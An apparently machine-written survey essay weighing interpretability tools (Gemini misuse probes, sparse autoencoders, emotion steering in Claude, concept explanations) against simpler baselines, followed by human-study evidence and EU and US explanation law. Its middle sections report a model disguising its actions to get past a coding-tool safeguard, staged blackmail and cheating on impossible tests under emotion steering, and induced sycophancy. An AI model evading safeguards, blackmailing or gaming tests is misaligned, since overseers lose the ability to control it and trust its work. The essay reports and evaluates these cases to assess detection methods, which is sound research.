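TCAV on an image classifier needs little storage by comparison. The large ResNet-50 layer that Schmalwasser and colleagues describe has 100,352 activations, which take 0.4 megabytes per photograph in 32-bit numbers. A set of 120 striped photographs takes 48 megabytes, so storage can't be the reason cloud providers left concept tests out of their services.

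## Do tools that read a model's internals beat simpler ones in real use?

Many problems with language models can be solved without reading their activations. To block dangerous requests, a company can have a second model read them, and to get a calmer chatbot, it can ask for calm in the prompt. Reading activations is worth the extra work only if it does the job better or more cheaply, or reveals something the alternatives miss.

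### Screening requests to Gemini

Google DeepMind uses probes in the public versions of its Gemini models to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes, which included tests on requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds almost no cost because it uses activations Gemini has already computed, while having a second language model read every request can double the cost of a service.

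A plain linear probe averages its scores for all the tokens in a prompt, so it can easily miss a short harmful request in a long document. Suppose 20 harmful tokens score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is (200 − 80) / 100 = 1.2, which is above a threshold of zero. If someone adds 100,000 tokens of harmless code, the average falls to almost −1.

Kramár and colleagues therefore average over windows of ten tokens, using learned token weights, and take the highest average. In the example, the highest average is 10 regardless of the prompt's length. But a longer prompt has more windows that could cause a false alarm. One design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

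The table compares the selected probe with a plain one and with three Gemini models that read the prompts as text. The second column shows the average of the published miss rates for five sets of attacks.

| Classifier | Attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
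| Selected probe | 16.5% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 29.3% | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Plain linear probe | 58.8% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |

Real attacks are rare, so a service that often blocked ordinary users would be useless. The weighted error therefore counts false alarms on ordinary prompts most heavily. The published scores fit this formula:

$$\text{error} = \frac{50 \times \text{ordinary prompts flagged} + 5 \times \text{attacks missed} + 2 \times \text{security questions flagged}}{57}$$

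The "security questions" are harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as a request to explain a famous data breach. With these weights, the probe's error is 2.64% even though it missed about one in six attacks, and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories.

One of Kramár and colleagues' other probes had an error of 2.50%, worse than that of Flash or Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models. The main advantage of probes is their cost, which the researchers put at less than a ten-thousandth of a language model's.

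Combining the probe with Flash worked best. The software uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and sends the uncertain prompts to Flash. When about 8% of the prompts went to Flash, the error was lower than with either method alone, although the error bars are wide. Google DeepMind made these measurements on its own model, and much of the test data is private.

Like a concept activation vector (CAV), the probe is built from labelled examples and a layer's activations, but it only produces a score, and nobody uses it to explain why Gemini answered as it did. Goodfire has described a related product at the Japanese internet company Rakuten, where probes on SAE features detect personal information in users' messages. That account also comes from a company with an interest in the result.

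### Evidence in pre-release audits

Anthropic uses evidence from inside its models to help explain behaviour it has already observed, and it includes this work in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, has a section on "white-box" investigations, which examine the inside of the model. For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic tried SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) as practical tools in its alignment assessment. Two months later, the card for Claude Mythos Preview covered large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results.

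*Claude Mythos Preview System Card* also describes an incident in which a safeguard in Anthropic's coding tool stopped an earlier version of the model from starting a process with extra permissions. The model acknowledged that the block was appropriate, then tried to get around it by disguising what it was doing. Internal features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during such episodes. Anthropic concluded that these versions were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where their output and written reasoning left this ambiguous.

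The features provide relevant evidence because the transcript alone shows the attempt but not whether the model represented it as deception or as an ordinary workaround. But "aware" is a strong word, since a "concealment" feature might also be active when a model only reads about concealment. Ruling this out would require checking how active the same features are when the model has a good reason to hide something, such as a user's password.

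The features also didn't stop the attempt. A second intervention by the coding tool did that, by checking the model's actions.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The emotion directions that Anthropic used to steer Claude come from *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each emotion, they took the average activation on its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, a difference of means much like the one Pahde and colleagues recommend for CAVs. They then removed from the results the directions along which activations vary most in emotionally neutral text.

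One test varied only the dose of Tylenol that a user reported taking. As the dose rose to a dangerous level, the model's internal representation of "afraid" became more active and its representation of "calm" became less active. A simple list of emotional words would not have detected the difference.

In another experiment, researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" direction tended to have high ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have low ones (−0.74). Strengthening "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. The directions therefore affect the model's choices as well as correlating with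 them.

In the staged blackmail test, the model resorted to blackmail 22% of the time without steering, according to Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, a summary for general readers. Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, with a length 5% of their typical size. Steering towards "desperate" raised the rate to 72%, and steering towards "calm" reduced it to zero. The tests used an early version of the model, and Anthropic says the released version rarely blackmails anyone.

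The researchers also gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or write code that cheated. Steering the model towards "desperate" rather than away from it raised how often it cheated from about 5% to about 70%. In some of these cases, the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical, so someone reading only that text would have had no warning.

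Such cases are a good reason to look at activations. Still, a reviewer could have caught at least one of the cheats by reading the code. The task was to sum a list of numbers quickly, and the program checked ten of them, assumed the rest followed the same pattern, and used a formula.

Anthropic suggests monitoring emotion directions during training and use, as an early warning of bad behaviour. The steering results don't show how well this would work, because they only measure what happens when someone strengthens a direction. An alarm also needs a low rate of false positives in ordinary use. Suppose a model cheats in one of every 10,000 conversations, and an alarm catches 90% of these cases but also flags 1% of the other conversations. In a million conversations, it would catch 90 of the 100 cases of cheating and raise 9,999 false alarms.

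Instructing the model to stay calm and report impossible tasks is simpler than steering and might also reduce cheating. The cheating rates under steering don't by themselves show which method works better. All the results come from the company that makes the model.

### Sparse autoencoders against plain probes

Someone with labelled examples of what they want to detect can train a linear probe directly on the activations, or run the activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and train the same kind of classifier on its features. The SAE computes its features from the activations, so they can't add information, but they might make the existing information easier to find. If one feature already stands for the concept, the classifier only has to learn one threshold instead of thousands of weights, which should help most when examples are scarce or contain mistakes.

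*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested this idea in such difficult conditions. Probes using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) beat the alternatives on some datasets. Because SAE probes could be useful even if they lost on average, the researchers also added them to combinations of other methods, but this did not consistently improve performance. SAEs had also seemed promising for detecting poor-quality data and accidental correlations, but the researchers got similar results with simpler methods.

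*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative" than those the same researchers had published a few months earlier. The researchers also warn that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness, because newer SAEs rebuild activations more accurately without a matching improvement on practical tasks.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure. They trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts and tested them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which also needed little compute. Because of this and parallel work, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority "for the moment".

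The 2026 Gemini work, which involved four of the researchers behind the 2025 post, continued in this direction. None of the designs in its main comparison uses an SAE. However, its results qualify the researchers' earlier enthusiasm for linear probes, because a plain linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts. Replacing it with a better probe cut the weighted error by more than half.

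### Steering against prompting

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering 500 concepts in two open Gemma models, with two and nine billion parameters. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features, and a language model wrote 144 training examples for each. The methods that learn from examples used these, while the SAEs had learned their features from unlabelled text.

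The detection test measured AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on three scales: whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/\text{concept} + 1/\text{instruction} + 1/\text{fluency}}$$

A zero on any scale makes the overall score zero, so a model that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but ignores the question scores zero.

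| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

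LoRA and LoReFT are lightweight forms of fine-tuning that train small additions to a model's weights (LoRA) or activations (LoReFT). ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

A linear probe was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering with it. As critics of ordinary CAVs had argued, the direction that best separates examples need not be the one that changes behaviour. The detection test was also rather easy, since a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914. It therefore can't show much about how useful activations are for detecting concepts that aren't obvious from the wording.

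Prompting scored about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger, while SAE steering scored below 0.2 on both. Wu and colleagues attribute the weak SAE results partly to automatic labels, which often describe particular words instead of broader ideas. When they chose features using the training examples, detection improved greatly but steering did not.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) challenged these results by choosing features differently. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums on subjects such as cooking, law and sports, and looked for SAE features that were often active in posts users had tagged with a certain topic and rarely active in others. They also favoured features with a direct effect on the model's next words, but this helped only modestly. Features chosen mainly by when they are active therefore often had the effect their labels suggested.

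On several forums, SAE steering did about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*, but worse than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen chose features at random and used Neuronpedia's labels, they largely reproduced the original poor scores. This suggests the choice of features and labels explains much of the difference.

But the LoRA figure isn't directly comparable, because it comes from other concepts. Tags such as "baseball" are easier to work into an answer than many automatic labels, and prompting also scored higher on the tags. Wu and colleagues started with a concept and looked for a feature, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the tags and features for pairs that matched well. A developer who needs to control one particular behaviour can't choose whichever concept has the best match, and the SAE may have no good feature for that behaviour.

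Jørgensen and Hansen also say that *AxBench* used one steering strength for all features, while they chose a strength for each. But Wu and colleagues report choosing a separate strength for each concept in *AxBench*, so this probably doesn't explain the improvement.

SAE steering therefore looks much less weak after the 2026 results than it did in 2025, but it still isn't a substitute for prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call it "controlled damage" and see it mainly as a research tool for testing whether a feature has the effect its label implies.

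### What should count as success?

Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in December 2025 that researchers should judge interpretability by how useful it is in practice, choosing a task with a measurable result and trying the simplest method first. The comparisons with baselines strongly support this approach. Researchers had spent years improving SAEs before tests showed how often a linear probe did the same job.

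Those tests favour probes in one respect, though, because someone had already decided what to detect and collected examples of it. SAEs are most useful when nobody knows what to look for, as when researchers used ACE, another interpretability method, to find that an image classifier recognised basketball by the players' jerseys. A fairer test of discovery would hide a flaw in a model and compare how often teams find it with and without access to the model's features. The teams without access should still be able to question the model and search its training data, because otherwise the comparison would again lack a strong baseline.

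In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott objected more broadly that trying to explain models through their detailed mechanisms is misguided, because such complex systems are unlikely to have explanations simple enough for people to follow. They would rather study a model's overall behaviour and its broad internal representations. This criticism applies much more to circuit tracing than to probes or emotion directions, which don't require anyone to understand the whole network.

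In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Stanford researcher Christopher Potts defends the search for basic understanding. He wrote it for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. He also helped create *AxBench*, so his optimism doesn't depend on SAEs in particular. In reply to those who think large networks are too complex to understand, he argues that they should be easier to study than living things because people designed them as closed, deterministic systems. That is a reason to expect progress, but it doesn't guarantee short explanations, just as chess players who know all the rules often can't explain why a computer's move is best.

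Potts disputes the claim that interpretability hasn't improved AI. He points to a 2013 attribution method that helped its inventors build a better image classifier, and to the discovery of induction heads, a copying mechanism in transformers that influenced later designs. He also counts informal analysis of how networks learn as interpretability. Almost nobody could deny that interpretability is useful under such a broad definition, but these examples provide little evidence about whether SAEs or circuits are worth the effort.

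On safety, Potts largely agrees with the sceptics and had no success story to offer. When OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter users excessively in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it through further training and a new system prompt. As far as the public knows, no analysis of the model's internals played a part.

The emotion study has since come closer to the kind of result he wanted. Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering Claude towards "loving", "happy" or "calm" made it more likely to give in to users who were wrong. Steering it away from them reduced the flattery but made the model harsher. In one example, a user believed his paintings predicted disasters. When the researchers strengthened "loving", the model encouraged the belief, and when they weakened "calm", it swore at him and told him to see a psychiatrist immediately. The experiment identifies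 something that contributes to flattery, but developers would need a more precise way to reduce it.

Potts would rely on extensive adversarial testing in the near term if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to fail eventually as situations become more adversarial. He advises the field to pursue concrete improvements to models and to depend less on AI safety for its purpose.

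Biology is another possible use for these tools. Goodfire and the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. They found features that match known structures, such as the boundaries between the parts of a gene that cells keep and the parts they cut out. Nobody had labelled these structures for the model, so the match suggests that it learned real biology. To contribute something new, a feature would have to lead biologists to a structure they didn't know, which they could test in the laboratory.

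## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

Researchers have studied whether people like an explanation, whether it helps them predict the model's output, and whether it improves their decisions. Success on one of these measures is weak evidence about the others. A doctor may like seeing which parts of a scan influenced a diagnosis, yet be unable to predict the model's diagnosis of the next scan. She may also learn to predict the model perfectly and still follow it when it is wrong.

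### Belief in wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) recruited 950 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers for 19 small studies of image classifiers. They compared four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, while ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are prototype networks of the kind Rudin recommends.

In one task, workers saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and had to pick the right one, so random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The researchers used bird species and hid their names so that workers had to rely on the explanations. The last column of the table covers only photographs that the model had classified correctly.

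| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right class picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With Grad-CAM, workers believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. When the model had misclassified a bird, which is when a decision-maker most needs help, they picked the right class only 26% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet.

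Kim, Meister and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust a model even when it is wrong. Their design can't quite show this, because no group judged the predictions without explanations, and some workers may have been inclined to believe a computer anyway. The small difference between workers' belief in correct and wrong predictions is stronger evidence, since it doesn't depend on how trusting they were to begin with.

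The prototype results are also disputed. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people for fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, hiding the activation values, and splitting the prototypes by class, which many of these models don't do. Showing people a fuller explanation might have helped, though the complete ProtoPNet explanation of one prediction has ten prototypes with their source images, heat maps, scores and weights.

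Workers still wanted explanations, even though the explanations had hardly helped them find mistakes, and they were willing to give up more accuracy for them when mistakes would be more serious. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 percentage points more accurate for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving.

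### How many concepts can people use?

*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2022), which also found that CAVs depend on the choice of dataset, tested explanations that name concepts, unlike heat maps and prototypes. Each explanation scored a class by adding up weights for the concepts in a photograph. The 125 participants, also from Mechanical Turk, ticked the concepts they could see and then chose which of four classes the model had predicted.

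Overlooking one concept can change the result. Suppose a bed adds 2 points to "bedroom", a desk adds 1.5 to "office", and a lamp adds 1 to each. In a photograph with all three objects, "bedroom" scores 3 and "office" scores 2.5. Someone who overlooks the bed gets only 1 for "bedroom", so "office" has the higher score.

Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively, and a fourth saw ten example images of each class instead. For the concept groups, each class was scored from the concepts people ticked, and the last column shows how often the highest-scoring class matched the model's prediction.

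| Explanation | Median time per image | Concepts recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 s | none to tick | 60.0% |

The researchers used only photographs for which the correct ticks would lead to the model's prediction, so perfect recognition would have given 100%. Participants fell short of that because they made mistakes. Concepts gave people hardly any advantage over example images and took longer to use.

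When participants could choose explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the study doesn't show that performance drops sharply at 32. Recognition was already poor with 8 concepts, accuracy barely changed between 8 and 32, and nobody did the task with 64.

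Even so, concept methods often far exceed this range. The bird bottleneck by Koh and colleagues has 112 attributes, and Steerling-8B has about 33,000 named concepts. Software can limit the display to the few that matter most for one prediction, but then users don't see everything that contributed to it.

The recognition figures are also relevant to correcting concept bottlenecks, because Koh and colleagues tested corrections with a simulated expert who was always right. These participants missed 28% to 43% of the concepts in the photographs, though a radiologist would surely do better on X-rays than a crowd worker on indoor scenes.

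Concept explanations may help people most when a model relies on something odd that a concept makes obvious, as with the biased husky classifier that Fel and colleagues used to test CRAFT.

### Better decisions for some clinicians

Crowd workers have little at stake and no training in the task. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so estimating age by eye was new to them.

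Each clinician judged 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. They worked alone in the first stage, saw the model's estimate in the second, and also saw an explanation of it in the third. The explanations highlighted parts of the image and showed similar parts of training images whose age was known.

The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanations. Only the first improvement was statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

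Six clinicians improved when they received explanations, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6. The average change across all ten was an improvement of 1.4 days, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so a useful benefit remains possible. Two of the four declines were no more than 1.2 days and may be due to chance. Everyone saw the explanations last, so practice may have contributed to the improvements.

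Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them were more likely to have improved, which suggests that many could tell whether they had benefited. The clinician whose error grew most, however, wrote that it was "interesting seeing visually" how the AI had reached its estimates. Clinicians could only report a benefit after using the explanations, and their age, experience and earlier opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit.

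The explanations didn't increase trust, although people often expect them to. On a five-point scale, average agreement with "I trust the algorithm" went from 3.3 to 3.0, and agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" from 2.5 to 3.1. Neither change was statistically significant. Nicolson (2024) first described this experiment in a thesis, *Towards useful interpretability for medical imaging*, and wrote there that explanations can reduce trust and performance if they don't match how users make decisions. The published article presents this only as a hypothesis.

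*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes a more encouraging medical study. Clinicians received a mixture of correct and incorrect recommendations, and those who were also given explanations were better overall at accepting the correct ones and rejecting the others. But Nicolson and colleagues cite an experiment on choosing antidepressants in which explanations of wrong recommendations led clinicians to make worse decisions. An explanation can make bad advice more persuasive, so a trial needs to include enough bad advice to detect this effect.

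Some of the sonographers complained that the highlighted regions had no visible connection with the image they were judging. Nicolson and colleagues note that clinicians usually reason with measurements and anatomical landmarks, and suggest linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines. A concept bottleneck could do this by predicting the measurements first. That makes one worth testing with sonographers, but results for prototypes and heat maps don't show how it would perform.

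### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, included some kind of human study.

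The true share is probably higher. The search matched only abstracts with a word such as "human" or "user" just before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview", so it would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study" or "50 participants". The total also includes papers that mention explainable AI but don't propose a new kind of explanation, and not all of those need a user study.

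Suh and colleagues reply that even if their estimate were ten times too low, the true figure would be only 7%. They also cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five evaluated the method with users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. One in five is a better estimate for papers that propose methods, because Nauta's team didn't rely on a narrow phrase search of abstracts, but it is still low for a field that promises to make models understandable.

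Many of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen didn't report how many people took part, and others relied on two or three experts or on students standing in for pilots and doctors. Some asked participants whether they found the method explainable, which at best measures whether they liked it.

Cost is a poor reason to skip a basic test with human participants. One of the HIVE studies of Grad-CAM cost $70 for 50 participants, although designing the task and its interface took much more work. Cost is a bigger obstacle to comparing many methods on many models, so researchers have looked for a substitute for people.

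### Language models in place of people

Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *ConSim*, had language models take the part of users. Their test measures simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a model's outputs after seeing explanations of it. It has three steps:

1. The language model reads a description of the task and, in some versions, a list of the concepts that matter for each class.
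2. It sees example texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without an explanation of each.
3. It predicts what the classifier will say about new texts, this time without explanations, which would give the answer away.

The score is the share of predictions that match the classifier's. The researchers tested 24,560 combinations of classifiers, datasets, explanation methods and prompts for about $7. The same number of human studies would have cost $1.7 million at $70 each. Non-negative matrix factorisation, the technique behind CRAFT, performed best overall.

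A follow-up by some of the same researchers undermines the simplest version of the test. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models could score well with little help from the explanations. Half of the test texts were ones the classifier had got wrong, so a language model that always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. With only the task description and the class names, scores exceeded 0.7 on several datasets. Even a language model that matched every correct prediction must then have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes, because

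$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

The two models probably misclassified some of the same ambiguous texts, so explanations added little, even when some were clearly better than others. In a task with biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described a concept for "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Both methods averaged 0.712 on this task.

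One version of ConSim replaces the class names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the language model can't just solve the task itself. Poché and colleagues got around this safeguard with an explanation that only names the predicted class. It matches "Class_0" to "surgeon" without showing how the classifier recognises surgeons, yet it outscored every real concept method.

They recommend including this empty explanation as a baseline, testing more of the classifier's mistakes and using several language models. With these precautions, automated tests could help researchers decide which methods deserve a study with people. The tests can't replace that study, as Poché, Jacovi and colleagues had already said of ConSim. A language model can't show whether 32 concepts would overwhelm a person, and a simulatability score doesn't measure whether anyone makes better decisions.

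### What practitioners report

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who had used explanations for language software, ten in industry and five at universities. Eleven said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. Eight had used SHAP, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods such as integrated gradients. They also listed others, including attention scores and decision trees, but no concept-based methods.

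Some complaints were about software, such as slow computation and unmaintained libraries, but even perfect software wouldn't fix the others. Interviewees didn't know how to judge whether an explanation was good, and explanations that made sense to them often confused clients. An engineer without medical training may not be able to interpret an explanation of a medical text. Named concepts might help clients, but someone would still have to check that the names were right.

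Roy, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *From Questions to Insights*, examined 663 questions, mostly about SHAP and LIME, from the programming forum Stack Overflow. They also asked 52 practitioners, about a third of them academics, which problem affected their work most.

| Problem | Share of questions | Practitioners most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the tool to a model or workflow | 31.1% | 19.2% |
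| Plots and displays | 30.0% | 5.8% |
| Incompatible software | 20.4% | 7.7% |
| Installation | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Performance and resources | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Conflicting explanations | 2.1% | 36.5% |
| Preparing or combining data | 1.5% | 5.8% |

The first four problems account for 90% of the questions, but conflicting explanations troubled practitioners most. Roy and colleagues suggest that questions about conflicts are less common because people have to get a tool working before they notice that it disagrees with another. The forum itself is probably another reason, since a programmer can post an error message and get a fix, but the question of which of two explanations to believe may have no answer that fits in a few lines of code.

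The categories are also somewhat imprecise. "Performance and resources" includes inconsistent SHAP results and mismatched LIME probabilities, which could come from faults in the method, the software or the user's code.

### Faulty software, faulty methods or too little demand?

Software faults delay people who have already decided to use explanations. Half of the questions about fitting a tool to a model had no answer. Among installation questions with an accepted answer, the median wait was about 35 hours. More than half of the practitioners surveyed strongly agreed that better documentation would help. Framework developers and library maintainers can fix many of these problems.

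Framework developers can't fix disagreement between methods by writing better code. Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both are implemented correctly. Developers could at least document what each method measures. In the HIVE and sonographer studies, the researchers had already dealt with installation and display, and the benefits were still small or uneven. This is the best evidence that the explanations themselves are part of the problem.

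Demand for explanations in general seems real. Seven of the 15 interviewees had worked on projects where explanation was a main requirement, and five more had treated it as an extra feature. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, 79% of the clinicians surveyed agreed that understanding how AI produces its outputs increases trust. But people who ask for an explanation may make little use of it. One sonographer wrote that if an algorithm had been proven accurate, "this is as much explanation as I need".

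These studies provide much less evidence of demand for concept explanations. Dhaini and colleagues invited only people with experience of explainability, and none of the methods the participants reported is concept-based. None of the nine Stack Overflow tags in the other study refers to TCAV or Captum. But people don't ask for a method they have never heard of, and those who can't collect the example images may give up without posting a question. A trial that gave teams working software and a ready-made set of concepts for their field would show how many still had no use for concept explanations.

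## Does the law require explanations that concept methods could supply?

People rarely ask specifically for concept explanations, but a law could create demand for them. If lenders and hospitals had to explain decisions through named concepts, software vendors would have a strong reason to support TCAV or bottleneck models. Several EU and US rules require or encourage explanations. They differ in who must explain what to whom, and none of those discussed here requires a particular method.

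### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that software makes without human involvement and that significantly affect someone, such as refusing a loan. When it allows such a decision, the organisation responsible for the data must give the person, if they ask, "meaningful information about the logic involved".

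The Court of Justice of the European Union defined this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit was very good. The company told her only that certain socio-demographic data had equal weight in her score, and claimed that trade secrets protected the rest. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the calculation.

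The Court of Justice held that the customer has a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied", in a form that lets her understand which of her data the company used. The company must provide this explanation even if its model is complex. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A circuit diagram of a network would be a poor answer for the same reason. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

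The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal issue. A simple, persuasive account of how a model might have reached its answer doesn't satisfy the Court if the model reached it another way. If the profile behind the refusal differed from the favourable score the customer saw, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

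The right covers only fully automated decisions, so it doesn't apply if a loan officer makes the decision and treats the score as one consideration among several. But a lender can't avoid the rule simply by buying its scores from another company. The Court held in 2023 that a third party's score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects about automated decisions*.

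### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty that applies whether a person or a program made the decision. Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues, requires them to notify applicants they refuse. The notice must either give specific reasons or, as America's Credit Unions explains in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, tell applicants that they have 60 days to ask for them. If an applicant asks, the lender must supply the reasons within 30 days.

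Regulation B's adverse-action rule requires lenders to state their principal reason or reasons. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Lenders can use a sample form with a checklist, but the regulation's Appendix C warns them against ticking the closest reason on the list if it isn't the factor they used. Like the European ruling, the rule requires accuracy, but the applicant receives a short list of reasons rather than an account of the procedure.

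### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's network scores loan applications from 0 to 100, and the bank automatically refuses anyone below 60. The average applicant scores 65. One applicant, who scores 48, has missed payments in the past year, owes a lot and started her job recently, but her income is good. The table shows the explanation she might receive under each of five approaches.

| Approach | Explanation |
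|---|---|
| Plain documentation | "Our model learned from past loans. It considers income, debts, employment and payment history." |
| Attribution (SHAP) | "Compared with our average applicant, missed payments cost you 11 points, debts 8 and your short time in the job 3. Your income added 5." |
| Changed data | "Without the missed payments, you would have scored 61, and we would have approved the loan." |
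| TCAV | "For 85% of the applicants we refuse, slightly more resemblance to people with unstable incomes would raise the model's refusal score." |
| Concept bottleneck | "The model rated your income as unstable and your debts as high. These ratings led to the refusal." |

The documentation fails under both laws because it would be the same for every applicant.

The attribution comes closest to what an American notice requires, since the bank can give missed payments and debts as the principal reasons. A European applicant can also learn from it which data counted against her. But the order of the reasons depends on whom the bank compares her with. Approved applicants tend to have small debts, so if the bank compared her with them instead, her debts might lower her score by 13 points and her missed payments by 11. A bank that gave only one reason would then cite her debts instead of her missed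 payments.

The attribution also can't show what would have changed the decision, because Shapley values don't predict the effect of removing one feature. Adding 11 points to 48 gives 59, which is still a refusal, but when the bank in this example removes the missed payments and reruns the model, the score is 61. The Court suggested this kind of answer, and the bank can produce it without gradients, concepts or an interpretability library. It might not be enough in the United States, because it leaves out the debts, which may be another principal reason.

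The TCAV result describes refused applicants as a group. The bank could report the derivative for this applicant alone, but that would only show whether a small move towards "unstable income" would raise her refusal score. She still wouldn't know which of her data had affected the decision. The result would be more useful to the bank's own staff, who could, for instance, check whether the network penalises something it shouldn't.

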